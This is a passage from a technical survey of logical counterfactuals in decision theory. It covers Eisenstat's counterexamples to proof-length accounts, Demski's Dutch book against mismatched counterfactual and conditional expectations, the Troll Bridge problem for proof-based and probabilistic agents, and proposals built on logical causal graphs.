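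A defender might object that the conjecture was about comparing two proofs, and this example has only one. Eisenstat answers this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The six steps still work, and the length of the resulting proof grows only with the logarithm of n, since the proof has to mention n but not count up to it. PA now also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", because running the agent to the end shows that it doesn't take action 1. But every proof of this is longer than n. Otherwise the agent would find one and take action 1, and PA would prove its own consistency as before.

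The gap is therefore exponential, far more than the factor of two that Garrabrant suggested. Choosing a different computable f doesn't help, because a short program can output an enormous number. For any such f, one can write an agent whose search limit is larger than f applied to the length of the short proof.

### The other accounts on the same problem

The provable-implication account also gives 0, since PA proves the implication and doesn't refute the action.

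Adding a chicken rule to the agent gives different results depending on the order of its checks. If the agent first checks whether PA refutes action 1, PA still proves that it takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent, and the answer is still 0. If it first checks whether PA refutes action 2, it gets the 10. It can reach action 1 only after finding that PA fails to prove something, which implies that PA is consistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and the agent takes it. But this is a lucky side effect of the order, and it concerns a different agent from the original, for which the account's answer remains 0.

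A logical inductor over PA also gives action 1 an expected payoff of 0 in the limit. PA does not decide "A() = 1", so by non-dogmatism the sentence's price has a limit above zero, say 3 cents. PA proves that if A() = 1 then U() = 0, so the limiting price of "A() = 1 and U() = 0" is also 3 cents, and that of "A() = 1 and U() = 10" is zero. Given A() = 1, the limiting probability of a zero payoff is therefore 3/3 = 1, and the daily conditional probabilities converge to it because the denominator does not go to zero. An observer who used this limiting expected payoff would approve of the agent's choice of action 2.

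Unlike the failure with the rich trader, this result doesn't depend on how the inductor distributes its early wealth, because any coherent assignment of probabilities over the extensions of PA that gives "A() = 1" a positive probability must agree with it. But it does depend on the theory. PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, refutes "A() = 1", so the limiting conditional probability of an inductor over PA+1 is 0/0. The same happens in the bounded version with PA itself. An inductor might still have sensible conditional probabilities there before it learns that the agent takes action 2, but this argument doesn't determine them.

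If an intervention replaces A() with the constant 1 in the code of U(), then U() checks whether PA is consistent and returns 10. PA alone can prove only that the result is 10 or 0. A reasoner who intervened but knew only what PA proves would be uncertain between the two, which is the weaker judgement that Eisenstat was willing to accept.

| Account | Payoff of action 1, unlimited search | Payoff of action 1, search limited to length n |
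|---|---|---|
| Proof length | 0 | 0 |
| Provable implication | 0 | No answer, as PA refutes the action |
| Conditional expectation in the limit | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Intervention | 10 | 10 |

### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

Eisenstat argues that the problem is in the first step of the proof, which infers from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but he argues that it isn't what we mean when we ask what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1. An intervention rules out such backward inferences, but he knew of no good equivalent for logical facts.

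Some formal requirements on counterfactuals fail to catch this mistake. Interventions in causal models obey three axioms, and one workshop participant had suggested testing logical counterfactuals against them. Reading "if x, it would be that y" as □(x → y), the axioms become:

- *Effectiveness.* If x held, x would hold.
- *Composition.* If w would hold given x, then adding w to the supposition x makes no difference to what else would hold.
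- *Reversibility.* If y would hold given x and w, and w would hold given x and y, then y would hold given x alone.

Provable implication always satisfies the first two, including on Eisenstat's problem, where it gives 0. It can violate the third, but sometimes for a good reason. PA may prove that each of two identical programs cooperates if the other does, without proving that either one cooperates. A commenter suggested that this is desirable, since two things that depend on each other can have more than one stable arrangement.

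When Eisenstat first posted the counterexample, he considered a defense of the conjecture, which was that counterfactuals may be relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us action 1 would yield 10, while for someone who reasons only in PA it would yield 0. He wasn't satisfied, because a lack of knowledge should leave the result of action 1 undecided in PA. Instead, PA implies a definite result, which involves an unexpected connection between the agent's choice and PA's consistency.

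Another commenter offered a slight defence of that connection, while mostly not believing it. Perhaps the agent can consistently think that freely choosing action 1 would make PA inconsistent and so cost it the money. This sounds absurd, but one-boxers say something similar about Newcomb's problem, that their choice settles the output of a calculation the predictor ran earlier. But they can point out that the predictor's calculation is a copy of their own, whereas PA's consistency depends on its axioms and rules and would be the same in a universe without the agent. The defence therefore needs a much looser idea of what a choice can settle than one-boxing does.

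A third reply depends on the choice of formal system, which Garrabrant left open. PA+1 proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" in a couple of lines, directly from the code of U(), and this is why 0 seems wrong. Eisenstat's example therefore looks like the kind that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. But one can rebuild the example by making both programs refer to PA+1 instead of PA, and then only a still stronger theory has the short proof. The reply works if we may choose the theory after seeing the problem, and the revised conjecture makes that choice explicit.

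### The revised conjecture and its failure

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which grew out of discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, adds the antecedent to a strong theory as an axiom and measures how far other statements are from the result. For a set of axioms S, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The *valuation* of φ is

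ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,900, the valuation of φ is 0.99. Valuations are useful mainly when S is inconsistent, since S then proves both φ and ¬φ. The revised conjecture is that "if A() = a then U() = u" is correct when, for large enough N, U() = u has a high valuation given the axioms of PA+N and the axiom A() = a.

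On Eisenstat's problem, PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and the axiom A() = 1 are together inconsistent, but U() = 10 follows from them at once. Proving U() = 0 seems to require Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which takes much longer. So the valuation of U() = 10 is near 1 and the valuation of U() = 0 is near 0, as Eisenstat wanted.

However, the result depends on how one presents the axioms. A commenter noted that mathematicians reason from a stock of useful theorems as well as from the axioms. If that stock includes Gödel's theorem, the contradiction is much easier to reach. Adding theorems to the stock doesn't change what is provable, but it shortens the proof of U() = 0 and so lowers the valuation of 10.

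The valuation is also uninformative when a contradiction has a short proof. If the shortest such proof has length k, every sentence has a proof of length at most about k + 1, because anything follows from a contradiction. All valuations then lie between 1/(k + 2) and (k + 1)/(k + 2), or between 0.1 and 0.9 if k is 8. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* suggests that this may be reasonable, since a mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. Naive set theory is a harder case because its axioms lead to a contradiction in a few steps, yet mathematicians reasoned with it mostly coherently before they noticed Russell's paradox. A commenter proposed measuring distance by how soon a particular reasoner would find a proof, which would fit this case but make counterfactuals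 depend on the reasoner.

Valuations aren't quite probabilities either. Suppose the shortest contradiction takes 600 lines, φ takes 300 and θ takes 200, and the three proofs have nothing in common. The valuation of φ is 600/900, or about 0.67. That of "φ and θ" is about 600/1,100, or 0.55, and that of "φ and not θ" is at least 200/800, or 0.25. If these were probabilities, the last two would add up to the first, but they add up to at least 0.80. The sums are approximately right when φ, θ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than that of the contradiction. A commenter added that a short enough proof of θ from φ also suffices.

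If there is a short proof that two payoffs for an action differ, their valuations cannot both be much above two thirds. A high enough valuation therefore identifies a single payoff, but Eisenstat showed that it can be the wrong one. His second counterexample uses an arithmetical sentence X that is unrelated to the decision and has no proof or disproof shorter than some length L, even in a theory with the soundness of PA as an axiom.

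- Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Action b pays 5.
- The agent takes action a if it finds a PA proof shorter than L that action a pays 10. Otherwise it takes action b.

The agent takes action b, because a short proof about action a would lead to a short proof of X. If we add the axiom that the agent takes action a, then by the agent's code its search succeeded, so PA proves that action a pays 10. Since PA is sound, action a pays 10. This argument is very short, and it is the same whether X is true or false. A proof that the payoff is 0 would have to establish ¬X, and no short proof of ¬X seems available. The axioms are inconsistent, so an unexpected shortcut might exist, but it is hard to see where it would come from if X is unrelated to the problem. The payoff of 10 therefore gets a high valuation even if X is false and action a would in fact pay nothing.

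Strictly, this refutes a version of the conjecture that uses soundness axioms instead of consistency axioms, but *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* includes an update acknowledging that the revised conjecture fails too. The short proof again relies on inferring from the action that the search succeeded, which is the flaw Eisenstat had already identified.

One commenter defended the answer of 10, arguing that if this agent took action a, it would be because it had found a proof, and then X would be true. The commenter began to doubt this argument on noticing that it reasons backward from the action to the proof, and considered replacing the agent's code with the action wherever the code occurs in U(). But that misses programs with different code whose outputs depend on the same mathematical facts. Inferring what such a program would do requires reasoning a short way back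 from the agent's action to the facts that produced it, then forward to the other program's output. The commenter therefore kept the conjecture as the best available candidate for an objective counterfactual.

This is a difficulty for Eisenstat's diagnosis, because a ban on all backward reasoning would also remove the link between an agent and an unlabelled duplicate, and capturing that link was the reason for using proofs. Still, the defence doesn't make 10 a good guide to choice. If X is false, someone who trusted the 10 and took action a would give up a guaranteed 5 for nothing.

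### Replacing proof length with probabilities

Garrabrant tried another way of capturing the idea in July 2015, based on a method by Demski for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It avoids measuring proofs, and so doesn't depend on the proof system. To build a counterfactual world for φ:

1. Start with a theory whose only axiom is φ. Any φ will do, as long as it doesn't contradict itself.
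2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Add the sentence to the theory if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with everything in the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat forever.

The probability of ψ given φ is the probability that the finished theory implies ψ. These are genuine probabilities, because the finished theory settles every sentence. For any ψ, either ψ or ¬ψ is true, and the process eventually draws the true one and adds it unless the theory already implies its negation.

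If φ → ψ has a simple proof and ψ is a complicated sentence, the process will probably draw the few short truths used in the proof before it draws ψ or ¬ψ. The theory then implies ψ. Garrabrant offered this as a plausible guess, not a theorem. Nobody could run the process as it stands, because that would require knowing every truth of arithmetic, but one can approximate a version that uses PA in step 3 instead.

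On Eisenstat's original problem, the outcome depends on the order of the draws. If "PA is consistent" comes early, it can enter the theory alongside "A() = 1" and lead to a payoff of 10, and the process later discards some axiom of PA. If the axioms needed for the six-step proof come first, the payoff is 0. Either order has some chance of occurring, so the proposal should give weight to both payoffs. This is closer to intuition than being certain of a payoff of 0, but the weights depend on the number of symbols in each sentence, which seems an odd basis for the answer.

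*Counterfactual Induction* instead modifies the logical inductor so that its traders bet on what follows from an assumption according to the length of disproofs. One motive is that an ordinary inductor often gives a false sentence a very low price long before it is refuted, and traders can then cheaply distort prices conditional on that sentence. Another is that people seem to evaluate a counterfactual by imagining that it holds and working forward, rather than by dividing one probability by another, for example when asked how a shock to Estonia's timber supply would affect pencil prices.

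Let A be a finite set of assumptions, possibly inconsistent. A first attempt at the value of φ given A is the length of the shortest disproof of A and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest disproof of A alone. If A takes 1,000 symbols to refute and adding φ cuts this to 50, the value of φ is 0.05. But if φ has nothing to do with A, neither φ nor ¬φ shortens the disproof, and both get a value of 1. The final definition therefore uses a ratio of this kind only as an upper limit. Within that limit, the values may be any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy these conditions:

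- The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
- Sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, given A, have the same value.
- A itself has value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The last condition is weaker than the corresponding law of probability. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has value 1/2. The conditions on sums allow this. Any probability distribution gives the four groups of three a total probability of 3, since each event belongs to three of them, but their total value here is 2. If the market's prices are probabilities, a trader who bets against all four groups sells for 3 what is worth 2, and is sure to gain 1. The market therefore needs a more general kind of price. *Counterfactual Induction* conjectures that suitable values always exist when propositional logic alone cannot refute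 A, but doesn't prove that the last condition is compatible with the others.

The definition doesn't by itself fix Eisenstat's original problem, because its answer depends on which facts one chooses to hold fixed. Let A contain "A() = 1" and the axioms of PA used in the six-step proof. These assumptions are consistent and refute "U() = 10", so a payoff of 10 has value 0. Adding the consistency of PA to A makes the assumptions inconsistent and reverses the answer. "U() = 0" now leads to a contradiction almost immediately, while "U() = 10" does so only by way of Gödel's theorem, so 0 gets a low value and 10 a high one.

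Short proofs also don't provide the direction from cause to effect that Eisenstat found missing. A commenter asked what happens when φ and ψ each have a short proof from the other. If both are hard to refute, each gets a high value given the other. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* asks whether the correct counterfactuals contain such cycles. If two sentences really are counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different counterfactual worlds, no causal network without loops can produce the correct counterfactuals.

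## Whether counterfactuals should match conditional expectations

An agent can have one estimate of what it would get by taking an action and another of what it should expect on learning that it takes that action. The conditional expectation account defines the first as the second, so the two can't differ. Demski argues that an agent loses money if they do differ. But he also thinks the Troll Bridge problem counts strongly against computing counterfactuals from conditional probabilities, so he proposes a compromise in which the two estimates are equal but the first isn't defined as the second.

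### A Dutch book against mismatched expectations

A Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. The revised version of Demski's argument shows how to construct one whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action it thinks it might take.

In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is perfect, the first box holds $1, and the second holds either $10 or nothing. The agent is undecided and gives each action a probability of 50 per cent. It reasons causally, so it treats the second box as holding $5 on average whatever it does. Its counterfactual expectations are therefore $5 for taking only the second box and $6 for taking both, while its conditional expectations are $10 and $1.

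1. Before the decision, a bookie offers a bet for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays the contents of that box minus $5. Otherwise it pays nothing. Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects the bet to pay $5, and it gives that action a probability of 50 per cent, so it values the bet at $2.50 and buys it.
2. As the agent decides, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 10 cents. The agent can now take either action with or without selling.
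3. If the agent considers taking one box, its counterfactual expectation is $5, which makes the bet worth nothing. Selling looks better by 10 cents.
4. If it considers taking both boxes, the bet pays nothing, so selling again looks better by 10 cents.
5. The agent sells whichever action it takes, and has lost 10 cents on the two trades.

When the counterfactual expectation is the higher of the two, the bookie reverses the bet. The argument makes several assumptions about who bets, when, and on what:

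- The bookie knows nothing that the agent doesn't know.
- The bookie can trade both before the decision and during it, and the agent learns nothing in between.
- The bet is on the agent's own action and payoff, but trading it doesn't change the probability of either action.
- The agent values the bet by conditional expectations beforehand and by counterfactual expectations while deciding.
- The agent gives the action a positive probability.

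The bookie needs to know only the agent's two expectations and the agent's probability of taking one box. It doesn't rely on inside information, which would let someone win money from anybody, so the bookie's knowledge is not a problem.

Some critics think that between the trades the agent learns which action it is taking, so it can reasonably change its mind about the bet. Demski replies that considering an action isn't the same as learning that one will take it. Besides, if the agent will want to sell the bet no matter what it learns, it had no good reason to buy it.

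People who make Dutch book arguments commonly assume that the bets don't affect anything else. Small stakes make this more plausible, since a few cents shouldn't change a choice between dollar amounts. Demski admits that this isn't fully convincing, because different laws of probability might apply to things the bettor controls.

The way the agent values the bet is more open to question. An agent that looked ahead would foresee the resale and refuse to pay 20 cents for something it would later sell for 10. It would lose nothing, but it would turn down a bet it values at $2.50 because it couldn't trust itself to keep it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument that partly avoids this reply. In their first scenario, an agent that follows causal decision theory makes a single choice and loses money on average. They then extend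 the scenario to a Dutch book with choices at different times.

The requirement of positive probability limits the argument most. A causal agent that knows how it decides will be certain of taking both boxes, so it gives one-boxing a probability of zero and won't pay anything for the bet. For the action it does take, its counterfactual and conditional expectations are both $1, so there is nothing to exploit. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument against causal decision theory (CDT), points out that even when the probability is positive, the loss shrinks with it. If the agent is 1 per cent likely to take one box, its counterfactual expectation for doing so is 10 cents and the corresponding bet is worth about 10 cents to it.

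Demski replies that real agents are rarely certain of what they will do. He also treats a decision theory as advice for any agent, including one that doesn't always follow the theory. This matters for a commenter's objection about an agent that always intends to take both boxes and takes one only when forced to explore. The commenter argued that this agent needn't lose money, since the bet really is worthless whenever its intended choice goes through. Demski agreed that the agent might avoid losing money, but said that causal decision theory would still advise it to accept a sure loss.

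So the argument shows at most that the two expectations should agree for actions the agent might take. It doesn't show how to compute either, and Demski doesn't present it as a case for evidential over causal decision theory. *When is CDT Dutch Bookable* asks which assumptions would turn the sketch into a general theorem.

Some philosophers also resist the conclusion by holding that a deliberating agent should treat its action as evidentially independent of the past, as Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?*. The agent's conditional expectations would then be $5 and $6 as well, and evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both boxes. But this stops the bookie only if the agent also treats its action as independent of the past when it first buys the bet, which means ignoring the predictor's accuracy before it starts to deliberate. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists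 Rich?*, questions what arguments about money can show, since for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average. He describes a case with choices at different times in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

### Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

Troll Bridge is a version of Eisenstat's counterexample to the proof-length conjecture, with new payoffs and a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying, and −10 if the troll destroys the bridge. For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, a bad reason means faulty logic, so the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

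Suppose the agent is modal UDT and considers crossing before staying at each payoff. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the search never goes past a payoff of 0. The agent therefore crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0. But crossing never yields 0, so if PA proved that it did, PA would also prove that the agent doesn't cross. PA would then prove vacuously that crossing yields 10, and the search would have stopped there first. So the agent crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.

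Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument works inside PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, PA also proves that crossing yields 10.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also check the proof that the agent found and work out what the agent does with it. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
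5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent doesn't cross, because it can't also find a proof that crossing yields 10. If it did, the two proofs together would prove that it doesn't cross, but it would cross anyway, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

The order of the search matters here, as it did in Eisenstat's version. An agent that considered staying before it considered crossing would cross safely. A commenter raised a similar worry about how much the result depends on the agent's code. *Troll Bridge* replies that it's still concerning if such details determine whether an agent acts sensibly, and that one can redesign the troll to match the agent.

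Staying isn't obviously wrong for an agent that acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. The complaint is that it stays because it is certain the bridge would be destroyed if it crossed, when at most it should be unsure.

### Troll Bridge for an agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. Suppose that its probabilities respect logic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and 0 to whatever its theory refutes. Suppose also that it gives everything else a probability in between. It uses a probabilistic chicken rule:

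```
A():  if P(cross) = 0, cross
      if P(stay) = 0, stay
      otherwise take the action with the higher
        conditional expected payoff, and stay if they tie
```

The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. Let Q again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent's own theory can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent crosses.
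2. The agent crosses either because P(cross) = 0 or because crossing has the higher conditional expected payoff.
3. If P(cross) is positive, the agent's certainty of Q makes the expected payoff of crossing −10. Staying yields 0, so the agent would stay.
4. So the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. The troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if Q is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

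If the theory is sound, the chicken rule keeps P(cross) positive, so the agent compares −10 with 0 and stays.

The agent expects −10 from crossing, however small it thinks the chance of P(cross) = 0 is. If it thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it would be crossing for a bad reason, one would expect it to value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The size of the loss makes no difference either. The agent would turn down the chance of gaining 10 even if the penalty were a millionth of a unit.

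The proof seems to need an agent that already knows every theorem. One commenter objected that a real agent can find only finitely many proofs, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Troll Bridge* claims that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

Having the agent occasionally cross to explore doesn't help, because the troll can treat exploration as another bad reason for crossing. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, the agent gets 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely, and 0 for crossing when the troll destroys the bridge. The troll destroys it exactly when the agent is exploring. The Löbian argument then works much as before. If Q is provable, the agent crosses only when exploring or when P(cross) = 0, and the troll destroys the bridge in both cases.

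According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and stop. The post omits the details. A commenter elsewhere doubted the result and suggested testing a case where a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth wants to cross. Someone replied that such a trader couldn't override the proof in an inductor that moves a sentence's price to 100 per cent once it is proved.

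### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski separates Troll Bridge from merely unfair problems by asking whether an agent would refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and whether it still seems to have a way out. Nobody would call an agent irrational for refusing to cross because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, since it would be acting on a pessimistic belief.

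The original problem differs from two similar cases, because it seems that the agent could just cross and nothing would go wrong. In the first case, the agent learns purely by trial and error, and the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent explores. The result then depends on the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that expects crossing to be bad never learns otherwise, while one that expects it to be good crosses without exploring and gets 10 every time. In the second case, the troll punishes any crossing by an agent without a record of safe crossings. No agent can build up such a record, so staying is sensible.

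The reasoning also looks circular. *Troll Bridge* compares it to that of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. A player should work out where a move leads before taking it as a sign of incompetence. The agent's only reason for treating crossing as evidence of faulty reasoning is likewise that it expects crossing to go badly.

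A commenter argued that the proof-based agent is right not to cross. To cross, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. *Troll Bridge*'s author came to find this fairly persuasive for the proof-based agent, which can never justify taking a risk, but not for the probabilistic agent, which can. Another commenter thought that the agent's counterfactuals are right for an observer, who should expect the bridge to be destroyed if they know the agent's code and see it start to cross. On this view, the agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause.

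A bolder defence is to accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. If PA implies that the agent won't take an action and the agent takes it anyway, PA is inconsistent, and on this view that is no stranger than any other way events could contradict a theory. The reply was that this isn't absurd in itself but leads to bad outcomes, and that the agent seems to expect disaster only because it expects disaster.

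If these defences fail, the chicken rule is a problem, because the agent needs it to avoid spurious proofs but here it leads to another harmful Löbian proof. *Troll Bridge* also leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard and we must accept that agents will be vulnerable to it.

### The inferential and subjective theories

Demski distinguishes two views of counterfactual reasoning. On the *inferential theory*, an agent should reason about an action as it would about new information. An agent that uses probabilities updates on the action, and one that uses proofs adds the action to its axioms and sees what follows. Both the conditional expectation account and modal UDT do this. The inferential theory makes it hard to avoid Troll Bridge, because once the agent has proved that crossing implies disaster, adding "I cross" to what it knows lets it infer disaster.

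The *subjective theory* starts from an analogy with probability. The axioms of probability require P(¬A) to equal 1 − P(A), but they don't determine how likely rain is. In the same way, a theory of counterfactuals might contain only a few rules of coherence and otherwise allow agents to disagree about what would have happened. Demski long doubted that causal reasoning could solve Troll Bridge, because nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were correct. He later realised that Eisenstat didn't think an answer was necessary. (Jessica Taylor's "counterfactual nonrealism" sounds similar to Demski, though he thinks it also includes the inferential theory.)

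*Permissive counterfactual decision theory* is Demski's version of the subjective theory with as few rules as possible. It has a basic conditional C(A | B), meaning that A would hold if B did. Its one firm axiom is that if C(A | B) and B are both true, then A is true. An agent can therefore test a claim about an action by taking it. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

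The theory has no chicken rule, and it doesn't force exploration because exploring could be catastrophic. The agent experiments only when it thinks what it might learn is worth the expected loss. It can cross the troll's bridge, because a proof that crossing implies disaster doesn't force it to believe that disaster *would* follow if it crossed.

Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive theory, mainly because it doesn't require an agent's counterfactual expectations to match its conditional ones, so the agent could fall to the Dutch book. Eisenstat, who had favoured a similar theory, also came to accept the Dutch book argument.

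### Agreement in fact but not by definition

Demski proposes, as a compromise, that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations but may differ in hypothetical ones. An agent at the troll's bridge might have counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and conditional expectations that happen to be the same. It would act on the counterfactual ones.

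To repeat the Löbian proof, suppose that "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10" is provable. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and the payoff would be 10. So the statement's provability no longer implies its truth, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of the statement, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10, which leaves the bookie no difference to exploit.

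The troll could count any difference between an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations as a bad reason to cross. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. The troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and since that theory recommends staying, nobody could cross safely.

A commenter raised the harder objection that Demski simply assumes the agent expects 10 from crossing, when a real agent would need some method X for reaching that expectation. If X is enough like a system of logic, a new troll could destroy the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the Löbian proof would work inside X. Demski agreed that this is a serious concern. He hopes to avoid it by making the rules for counterfactuals so weak that X can't carry out the proof, but he conceded that the wrong starting beliefs could make his agent vulnerable again.

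The compromise also needs extra rules that make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gets good feedback. Demski calls a theory with enough of these rules *restrictive counterfactual decision theory*. The rules must not make the two expectations equal at every moment or force the counterfactuals to follow every proof, because the agent would then once again refuse to cross.

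### Repeated Newcomb with boxes of 1 and 10

To see why extra rules are necessary, let an agent using the permissive theory face the small Newcomb problem repeatedly. It learns through a logical inductor, whose traders bet on what each action would pay. The inductor contains two hypotheses:

- The *physical-causality hypothesis* treats the prediction as fixed. It values one box at 10p and both at 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box.
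- The *logical-causality hypothesis* lets the prediction vary with the action. It values one box at 10 and both at 1.

Suppose the physical hypothesis controls most of the money at first. If the agent is sure to take both boxes, p is 0 and both hypotheses predict a payoff of 1, so no money moves between them. An undecided agent should give a better test. If p is 0.5, the physical hypothesis sets the prices of the two claims at 5 and 6, but the agent will get either 10 or 1, as the logical hypothesis predicts.

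Suppose a trader backs the logical hypothesis by buying the claim about one box at 5 and selling the claim about both boxes at 6. If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the one-box claim rises to 10 and the trader gains 5. But p is now 1, so under the physical hypothesis, taking both boxes would have paid 11. The two-box claim therefore rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses 5. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader gains 5 on the two-box claim and loses 5 on the one-box claim, which falls to 0. With an ordinary conditional bet, the bookmaker would return the stake on the untaken action.

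| What the agent does | Trader's result if both claims remain in force | Trader's result if bets on the untaken action are refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | +5 − 5 = 0 | +5 |
| Takes both boxes | +5 − 5 = 0 | +5 |

The logical hypothesis is right about every payoff the agent receives, but under the permissive theory it doesn't profit from this. No observation settles the claim about the untaken action, so whoever dominates the market can keep that claim's price wrong. The agent may go on thinking that the untaken action would have got it 11, which preserves the difference between its expectations that makes the Dutch book possible.

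Demski tried to find a way for the logical hypothesis to profit against the physical one and failed, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the physical hypothesis can survive forever. A commenter suggested that the price of an unsettled claim could lie anywhere between what the two sides are willing to pay, which might let the logical hypothesis win. Demski said he would welcome that result.

The agent's belief isn't obviously irrational either. Eisenstat pointed out that an agent that only ever takes one box as an experiment might think that the predictor rewards experiments, and that the box would be empty if it took one box for the money. No experiment could refute this belief. Demski worries that a learning rule that lets an agent keep this belief may also stop it from learning simpler things, such as that $10 is more than $5.

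### Bets that a proof cannot settle

The refunded bets may offer a repair, but constructing them in the usual way brings back the Troll Bridge problem. The usual conditional bet includes shares of "the agent crosses safely". Once someone proves that crossing leads to disaster, the price of those shares falls to zero, which takes the conditional probability of a safe crossing to zero as well.

Demski suggests a contract that traders can't divide into separate shares. It pays if the agent crosses safely, pays nothing if the agent crosses and the troll destroys the bridge, and returns the stake if the agent stays. Traders couldn't profit from a proof that crossing leads to disaster until the agent crossed and the troll destroyed the bridge. If every actual crossing were safe, traders who bet on disaster would lose money, and the contract's price could stay high despite the proof.

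This means giving up the ratio formula even where it is well defined. Philosophers have considered other definitions of conditional probability for conditions with probability zero, but Demski thinks they still accept the formula elsewhere. The agent would probably also need the chicken rule, because a bet on an action it never takes always returns the stake. Demski thinks the rule would be safe, since the agent could still cross on the grounds that the contracts made crossing look good. He also admits that the proposal sounds like "a huge hack".

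Demski writes that he has "not yet concretely constructed any way out", and no worked-out version seems to have appeared since. He had hoped to show that the restrictive theory would do better than the permissive one at *tiling*, meaning that an agent able to change itself keeps its way of making decisions. He suspected that a permissive agent expecting problems like Newcomb's would want to modify itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Those versions may help with problems that the compromise was not meant to solve, such as XOR Blackmail, where the payoff depends on the agent's whole policy.

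## Accounts that cut logical links or avoid impossible antecedents

In Eisenstat's counterexample and in Troll Bridge, the harmful proof runs backward from the agent's action to whatever must have produced it. Causal decision theory blocks this kind of inference by cutting the links into the action before setting it, but this leaves a duplicate's action unchanged. Some accounts make the same cut in a graph of logical facts, where the agent and its duplicate depend on the same node. Others replace the impossible antecedent with a consistent description of the world in which the agent acts differently.

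### Intervening on a logical graph

Soares and Fallenstein draw a graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma between duplicates. The algorithm A() is at the top, with arrows to the agent's and the opponent's actions, which both have arrows to the payoff. To evaluate an action, the agent sets A() to that action and updates everything below it. Setting A() to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate and yields a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

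Suppose the opponent instead copies the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent's action then depends on A() and on a random variable. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent still cooperates. This result requires an arrow in the graph from A() to the opponent's action, and the formalism has no rule for when to draw one. Without the arrow, the calculation becomes the causal one, and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating.

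Causal decision theory has a milder form of this problem, since someone has to decide which transistors or neurons make up "the agent's action". Whoever builds a logical graph also has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and to recognise rewritten or disguised algorithms. Finding every exact copy would not be enough, because the 80 per cent opponent is not one.

Even a finished graph needs a rule for how changing one logical fact affects the others. Soares and Fallenstein had no such rule, and they point out that anyone who had one could do without the graph. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so the rule would directly determine how the environment's output changes. This led them to try proof search.

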